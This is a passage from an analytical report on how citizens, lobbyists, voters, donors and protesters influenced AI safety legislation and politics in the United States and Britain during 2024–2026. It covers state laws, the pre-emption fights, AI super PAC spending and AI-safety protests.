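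Citizens are harder to find in this episode than in the first. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three organisations. The law's main provisions match the experts' report, and its cuts match the companies' objections, which suggests that people with professional access settled the wording. The callers of 2024 may have helped by showing Newsom that a second veto would be unpopular, but only he and his staff know whether he thought about them.

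### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had already dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections, but the bill still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

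New York governors can offer to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass a second one, known as a chapter amendment, that changes it. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with something nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December after legislators won back a few provisions. The table shows how the bills changed, using figures from the Future of Privacy Forum and from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

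| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Every year | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
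| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | Never in this form | January 2027 |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is the clearest gain over California's law. A company must also report once it reasonably believes an incident has happened. New York will set up an office that oversees frontier developers and can write further reporting rules, and fees from the largest developers will fund it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out a loss in the final law, which uses revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. A new company with billions from investors and almost no sales can therefore avoid them.

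Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). Companies had been pressing her for months, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) names Alphabet and Meta among those that concentrated their lobbying on bills like this one. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed a text close to California's, because companies working in several states would face fewer conflicting rules. That is a reasonable benefit, but New York could have had it with a stricter law too, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

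Supporters of the bill also lobbied Hochul. A forum post, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, urged readers to phone her and correctly guessed that she might be holding the bill back to negotiate it down to the level of California's law. On 12 December more than 150 parents wrote to her. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Two campaign groups, the Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether, organised the letter, which asked her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it (Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

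Hochul did not do what the parents asked. Their letter reached her a day after Axios reported her rewrite and a week before the deal, so it could have helped Gounardes and Bores in the final bargaining. But City & State credits legislative leaders with the gains, and no published evidence shows that the letter influenced Hochul. The parents' part in the campaign also illustrates a problem with messages about nearer harms, which is that the bill they support may not address those harms. The RAISE Act concerned disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A bill aimed at what had happened to the parents' children would have looked different, and New York had passed a separate law on companion chatbots that May.

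### Illinois and the return of audits

Proposals to require independent audits of AI developers failed three times before Illinois enacted one. Governor Newsom vetoed an audit requirement in 2024, California's legislature cut one from SB 53, and New York's cut one from an early draft of the RAISE Act. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to hire independent professionals to audit their handling of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law of its kind. The rest of the law, which resembles California's and New York's, takes effect at the start of 2027.

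The Illinois audits are due to begin two years before the audits that companies got removed from SB 53 would have begun. The same few developers sell their models across the country, so one state's audit could reveal problems that affect users nationwide. Other states have chosen less strict versions. Connecticut started a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state choose up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems. A California law passed in September, SB 813, creates an official status for such organisations but does not require developers to use them.

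The history of audits gives campaigners a reason to count a lost provision as postponed, but it is weaker evidence of who should get the credit. MultiState predicted in January 2026 that AI safety advocates would push for audits, and Newsom's experts had favoured independent assessment, so Illinois legislators could have got the idea from several sources. Showing that citizens made a difference there would take more specific evidence, such as a legislator who changed position after hearing from constituents.

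### The fight over pre-emption

While states passed these laws, companies and the White House looked for a way to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the ban a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. A Senate version tied $500 million of broadband funding to the ban.

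The main argument for the ban was that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow. MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and more than 100 new laws. Most covered subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots. A large company can pay lawyers to track them all, but a firm with ten employees may decide not to sell in some states. This is the strongest version of the small-firm argument, and it applies much better to state laws as a whole than to SB 53.

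The moratorium's opponents rarely work together. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, they included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The attorneys general stood to lose laws they enforce, and the governors objected to Washington taking over state powers. Child-safety groups feared losing protections against chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Many conservatives distrusted the technology companies, and the activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis urged the audience of Bannon's programme to phone senators. Deleting a clause was easier for these groups to agree on than an AI law would have been.

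Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected that the ban would weaken state laws on children's safety and privacy. At the end of June she and Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. She abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban. The Senate approved their proposal by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

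That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to delete the ban once he had clearly lost. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the result to a handful of Republicans, so pressure on a few senators may have decided the outcome. The speed of Blackburn's reversal suggests that outside pressure mattered, but state officials, paid lobbyists, child-safety groups and ordinary callers all applied it in the same few days. Her office's phone records from that weekend would help separate their effects, but nobody has published them.

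Later in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law without Congress.

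No court has settled that argument, but states may back down before one does. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder version before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since the day he signed it and legislators had already delayed it once.

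Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of frontier developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats rejected it within days, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

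Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would leave alone state rules on children, government purchasing and companies that use AI, but it would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill could undo most of what the safety groups have won, even though it is more modest than a ten-year ban.

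The effect on state laws depends on whether the federal rule would be a ceiling or a floor. If Congress required companies to report incidents within ten days, a ceiling would end New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would let New York keep its deadline and override only California's, which is 15 days. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for a floor.

As of early December, no federal statute blocks state AI laws. SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect within weeks. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mixture of state laws to continue, possibly alongside a federal standard. A call to a member of Congress could now matter most to the state laws if it addresses whether that standard would let states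 set stricter rules.

### Whether average citizens influence policy

The claim that American politicians ignore ordinary people usually comes from a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

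Middle-income opinion seemed to matter when considered alone, but its apparent effect almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for affluent opinion and interest groups. A policy change had about an 18% chance of happening when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. When interest groups moved from strong opposition to strong support, the chance rose from 16% to 47%. Moving middle-income opinion over the same range, with the other two held constant, left the chance at about 30%.

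Ordinary people still often got what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the affluent. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in 2017 and found that most middle-income people and most affluent people took different sides on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, and middle-income people on 47%. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that with so much agreement, policy would look much the same whichever group politicians listened to.

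Omar Bashir made a more technical objection, that it is hard to separate the influence of two groups statistically when they nearly always agree. His simulations suggested that the study's model could miss real influence by the middle. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what government did. Gilens replied to Enns that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it too is a poor kind of democracy, since it fails when the two groups disagree. The criticisms weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence much more than they weaken the finding about organised groups.

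The AI laws fit that finding fairly well. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians supported SB 1047 by 62% to 25%, but the bill failed. In 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards, but Congress had not passed any. Majorities favoured safety rules throughout, so public opinion cannot explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 had failed. The positions of organised interests did change, with Anthropic backing SB 53 and some industry associations saying they would accept it with amendments.

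The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws fits the findings of "Testing Theories of American Politics" less well, because some of the richest companies in the world wanted it and lost. One explanation is that the ban also had organised opponents, including state governments and child-safety groups. Another is that American government makes change difficult for everyone. In the paper's data, even changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time. The two large changes, SB 1047 and the ban, failed, while two small ones, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, passed. That pattern would appear even if money had no influence, and a handful of cases can't show which explanation is right.

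Gilens and Page also compared business groups with mass-membership groups, such as unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP. The mass-membership groups had about half as much influence in total as the business groups. Their positions matched average opinion only slightly, so joining one doesn't guarantee representation, but it is a way for someone without money to belong to an organised group that has influence.

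### Groups to join or fund

The groups in these fights did different jobs, and they need different things from supporters.

| Type of group | Examples | What it does | What a supporter can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and lobbying | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project | Helps write bills, meets legislators, bargains over amendments | Money, expert knowledge, calls before a vote |
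| Campaigning | Accountable Tech, Tech Oversight Project | Runs petitions and organises public letters | Signatures, calls, a personal story |
| Parents and children | ParentsTogether, Common Sense Media | Presses for rules that protect families | Letters and testimony |
| Trade unions | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA | Lends a bill the weight of its members | Membership, a motion at a branch meeting |
| Legal | EPIC | Challenges agencies' plans and files arguments in court | Money |
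| Research | AI Now Institute | Studies the industry's power and proposes policy | Money |
| Volunteer | PauseAI US | Organises people who want to pause advanced AI | Time |

A donor should check a group's legal form. Gifts to an American charity are usually tax-deductible, but the law limits how much a charity may lobby. A separate "action" organisation may lobby without that limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Someone who wants to pay for lobbying on the FRONTIER Act would usually do better to give to an action organisation.

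People in the movement disagree about whether to put effort into insider groups or mass organising. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with contributing to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump then cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the act. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would do harm by tying careful policy experts to bad proposals and to protesters whom legislators consider cranks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argues instead that policy work will fail unless organisers build power from below by connecting AI to people's material lives.

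The American record offers some support for both expert lobbying and broad public campaigns. Staff wrote the provisions of SB 53, and a large membership would not have done that for them. But the safety groups' bills shrank whenever companies pushed back. Their allies' biggest victory over the companies, the defeat of the ten-year ban, came when the opposition reached far beyond AI experts. Lobbyists have more bargaining power when they can tell a senator that governors, parents and radio listeners are all angry about the same clause than when they bring only a briefing paper.

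People can do some of this work without a group. The Center for AI Safety has a web page that finds a person's state and federal representatives and helps the person send them a message. California's legislative committees let members of the public state their position on a bill at its hearing. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on its pre-emption statement. Anyone could send comments, and they went into the same public file as EPIC's.

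## Voting and campaign money in the 2026 American elections

While lobbyists fought over state AI laws, AI investors and executives began funding election campaigns through super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Citizens could vote in the primaries, in which each party's voters choose its candidate, and in the midterm elections of 3 November, which Democrats won.

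### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a political network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light AI regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. It supports Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

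Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. People who run frontier developers therefore finance both sides. Someone who wants strict rules may welcome Public First's help, but some of its donors have an interest in the details because their own company would have to follow those rules.

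The AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that raised a huge fund to punish its opponents and reward its friends in both parties. Legislators who fear such a fund may drop a bill before the group spends anything, so election results reflect only part of its influence.

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win is also a cheap way to gain an ally in the next Congress.

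Voters can't easily follow all of this money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Bores ran in the 23 June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, more than in any other House primary that year.

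Much of the advertising against Bores was not about AI. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him over his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the American immigration authorities. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for those authorities. They also list Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, among Leading the Future's donors. AI safety rules are popular, so criticising Bores for writing one might have helped him.

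Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but the result doesn't show that its spending caused his loss. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the result is hard to explain by money alone. Lasher might have won even if neither network had spent anything, because he also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerrold Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, and had Nadler's endorsement.

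Researchers could separate these causes with experiments. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists choose at random where and when some of its television advertisements ran. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising changed almost nobody's choice of candidate in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their usual party. Spending on the Bores race could therefore have moved votes, but nobody randomised it, and the two sides' effects may have cancelled each other out.

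Even if the money defeated Bores, it did not give Leading the Future an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The effect on other politicians could matter more. Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter legislators from regulating AI, but after losing he told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny reports. It could have done both, but California passed a law on independent AI assessors three months after the primary, which suggests that the defeat didn't deter every legislator. If it deterred some, the clearest sign would be fewer legislators sponsoring strict AI bills in 2027.

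### November's races

The table shows four November contests in which the networks spent money, with vote shares as of the morning after the election. All figures come from Sataua.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and a group that promotes data centres | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
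| Montana, 1st House district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from American Mission | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th House district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Think Big; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Defending Our Values | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Defending Our Values | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

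In South Carolina, the industry's money became part of the case against its candidate, Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called Graham "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as more interested in the president's data centre than in the cost of living. In Florida, the side that wants stronger safeguards spent more and lost. The winner, Moskowitz, was the sitting congressman in a very good year for Democrats, which explains his victory at least as well as anything the AI groups did.

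Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat Greg Abbott for governor of Texas after promising a moratorium on building data centres, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia also had tough positions on data centres in their platforms. Abbott had grown more sceptical of data centres before the vote, and so had Josh Shapiro, the Democrat who kept the governorship of Pennsylvania. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, thought public resistance had moved both men, though he hadn't seen their private polling. Such shifts suggest that voters can influence policy without voting anyone out.

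Newsweek also rated every member of Congress from 1 (an AI sceptic) to 5 (an AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This isn't strong evidence that they lost because they supported AI, since it leaves out the Republicans who won. If most of the winners were boosters too, the losers were typical of a party that did badly in the election.

Win rates have a similar flaw. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. These losses show that AI money can't guarantee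 a seat, but they don't prove that it repels voters, because most of the super PACs' money came from cryptocurrency and much of it went to Republicans.

### Whether AI decided votes

Polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said 1% of voters in its post-election survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the same voters put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that exit polls found data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

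Most of the difference comes from how the questions are asked. A voter who has to pick one issue will probably pick prices, the war in Iran or President Trump. The same voter can also call data centres a major factor when each issue is rated separately. Single-choice questions measure salience better, but they can miss indirect effects. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity bills, so some people who answered "the cost of living" may have been thinking partly of data centres.

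An issue changes a result only if it changes how people vote or whether they vote. Suppose that AI decided 1% of votes in South Carolina, matching Cygnal's national figure, and that all of those voters chose Andrews but would otherwise have chosen Graham. Without AI as an issue, Andrews's lead would have been two percentage points smaller, 2.4 instead of 4.4, and she would still have won. If half of those voters would have chosen Andrews anyway, the effect would be one point. Based on Cygnal's figure, AI could have decided only very close races. The exit polls allow for a larger effect, but they can't show how many people would have voted differently.

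Opponents of data centres mostly voted for Democrats, according to CBS News, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, researchers at the University of Massachusetts found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. They argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party. That is possible, but most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas. As with Quinnipiac's question about guardrails, such a preference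 does not necessarily determine how people vote.

Some evidence also points against a large effect. Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less to attack. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new subject. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, thinks data centres mattered but lists high prices, the war and the usual swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway.

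None of these surveys measures concern about losing control of AI separately, and a candidate can oppose data centres without having a view on how developers test their models. Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters were angry less because of one use of AI than because "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". If so, some of them were expressing helplessness by voting.

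### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Republicans now trust AI more than Democrats do, a reversal since late 2024. At that time, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a report on a survey of 5,154 adults. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, but that is unlikely to explain shifts of more than ten points in opposite directions.

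The change of president is a more likely explanation. People may have been judging who was in charge of AI as much as the technology itself. Trump has promoted AI and resisted calls to slow it down, and Americans' opinions of the economy also tend to flip when a different party wins the presidency.

Views on policy have not split in the same way. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In Newsweek's ratings, the parties in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Fortune reports that, among supporters, Republicans care more about competing with China and Democrats care more about environmental harm.

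Agreement between the parties can disappear quickly, as it did on climate change. In 1997 nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told the pollster Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap was over 30 percentage points, and American climate policy has since reversed with each change of government. A party that adopts AI safety as its own cause could pass a law sooner, but the other party would have more reason to repeal it. Campaigners who want rules to last therefore have good reason to recruit Republicans while most Republican voters still agree with them.

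In Britain, voters who have left Labour worry more about AI than those who have stayed. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, which uses a YouGov survey of 2,774 adults from December 2025, found that defectors who still trusted the state to act tended to go to the Greens, and those who didn't tended to go to Reform UK. According to the paper, AI is not the only cause. People who are unhappy with the government may simply be gloomier about many things, including AI. The survey was also taken before Andy Burnham became prime minister.

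### What a voter, volunteer or small donor can affect

A single vote counts most in a primary, because fewer people vote and many districts are so safe for one party that its primary effectively chooses the winner. About a fifth of eligible Americans voted in the 2022 primaries, while nearly half voted in the general election that November. About 90,000 people voted in the 2022 Democratic primary in the Manhattan district where Bores later ran, which has a population of more than 750,000. Dan Goldman won the Democratic primary in the neighboring district by about 1,300 votes. In the March 2024 primary for a House seat in Silicon Valley, two candidates tied for second place with 30,249 votes each. A recount put one of them ahead by five votes, and that candidate advanced to the November election.

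Voting in a primary can require planning. In New York, only registered members of a party can vote in its primary, and voters who want to change party for a June primary must do so by mid-February. Voters who care about AI can also ask candidates about a specific measure, such as independent audits, and publish their answers. A published answer is a public promise, unlike a general statement about responsible innovation.

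Volunteers can add more votes than their own. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a doorstep conversation raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people reached. Most later experiments found smaller effects. If the effect were five points, a volunteer who talked to 100 supporters would add about five votes, and 260 such volunteers would add 1,300, which was Goldman's margin. Very few general elections are that close, so the same work usually achieves more in a primary.

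Small donors can't match the super PACs in a race like Bores's, where equalling Leading the Future's spending would have taken 162,000 gifts of $50. Their money goes further when they give it directly to a candidate, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election, while super PACs pay the market price. It goes further still in races for state legislatures, which have passed most of the AI laws. New York's public financing programme adds $12 for every dollar of the first $50 that a resident gives to a participating legislative candidate in their own district, so a $50 gift becomes $650.

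## Street protests against AI companies

People can protest without waiting for an election, and since 2023 several groups have organised marches, walkouts and hunger strikes about AI. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at the group's rally on 21 November 2026 at around 1,000. This is fast growth, but the crowd was still small by London's standards.

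PauseAI, an international network founded in 2023, organises protests to demand a treaty that pauses work on the most advanced AI until developers can show it is safe. It does not let its members break the law. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

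Pull the Plug began in Britain in late 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to Transformer, they want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents would decide how AI should develop. An assembly might vote to let development continue, so Pull the Plug could achieve its goal without bringing about the pause PauseAI wants. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable, an American group, in August 2026. It wants to freeze AI development while the public and Congress set rules.

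### Google DeepMind's missing safety report

PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025 had an unusually narrow aim. A year earlier, Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish risk assessments of its models and explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had helped test them. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report.

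PauseAI (2025) still named a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but it asked Google for three smaller things:

- to count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- to publish a timetable for future safety reports;
- to say which government agencies and outside experts test each model, and when.

The organisers expected more than 100 people, and a few dozen came.

The protest came too late to have hastened the safety reports themselves, though journalists' questions may have done so. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the gap on 9 April. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google published a first report on 16 April, added a mention of unnamed outside testers on 28 April, and released a longer report, which it had promised in May, in late June.

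The campaign achieved more after the protest. PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published a letter to Google DeepMind from 60 parliamentarians. The letter made the same three requests as in June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, Google did not answer reporters who asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. This time, it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release, and it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

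This was a small change in a developer's conduct, the fifth level of result, because Google disclosed under pressure something it had previously kept private. It offered no timetable for future reports and maintained that it had kept its promises. The letter and TIME's questions probably explain the disclosure better than the June protest. PauseAI's leaders point out that Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a few months later, but the institute had its own reasons to ask for it, so the letter may not have affected that decision.

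### Hunger strikes, marches and a walkout

In September 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. They targeted companies rather than governments. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did the same. A short PauseAI protest had frustrated Trazzi, who told Transformer that pressuring a company takes quick publicity, daily visits and "actually being annoying". The strikers got attention, but no company gave them the promise they wanted.

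PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London in February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) reports that they asked the heads of the companies to publicly support a pause. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as writing on 12 September that "we must slow the pace", which is less than a pause. Two days later, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. The timing does not suggest that the march caused either statement, since both came seven months later, and Amodei's came only four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

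Irreplaceable held a walkout on 20 October in about 50 American cities and on college campuses. The walkout's 18 partner organisations included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, a poor turnout for the city where the industry is based. If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been around 1,200, though other cities may have drawn more.

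The table gives the level of result for each protest.

| Protest | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand | Level of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen | Timely safety reports and named testers | Attention, then a small disclosure after the parliamentarians' letter |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Individual activists | A handful | Companies stop racing to superintelligence | Attention |
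| London march, February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak, 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count | Company heads publicly support a pause | Attention |
| Downing Street, September 2026 | PauseAI UK | No published count | Government stops firms developing the next generation of AI | Attention |
| American walkout, October 2026 | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco, no national count | A freeze while Congress sets rules | Attention |
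| London march, November 2026 | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, or around 1,000 | A moratorium on the most advanced AI | Attention |
| London march, 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | State controls on AI and on data centre growth | Attention |

Nine days after the November march, Andy Burnham promised to seek an international agreement on AI, but nobody has produced evidence that the marchers influenced him.

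### Recruits and decisions

News events have drawn far more recruits than marches have. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after reports of rogue AI agents and an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, credited Coxon's warning for the surge. The group's protest outside Downing Street, covered in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), took place after the surge had begun.

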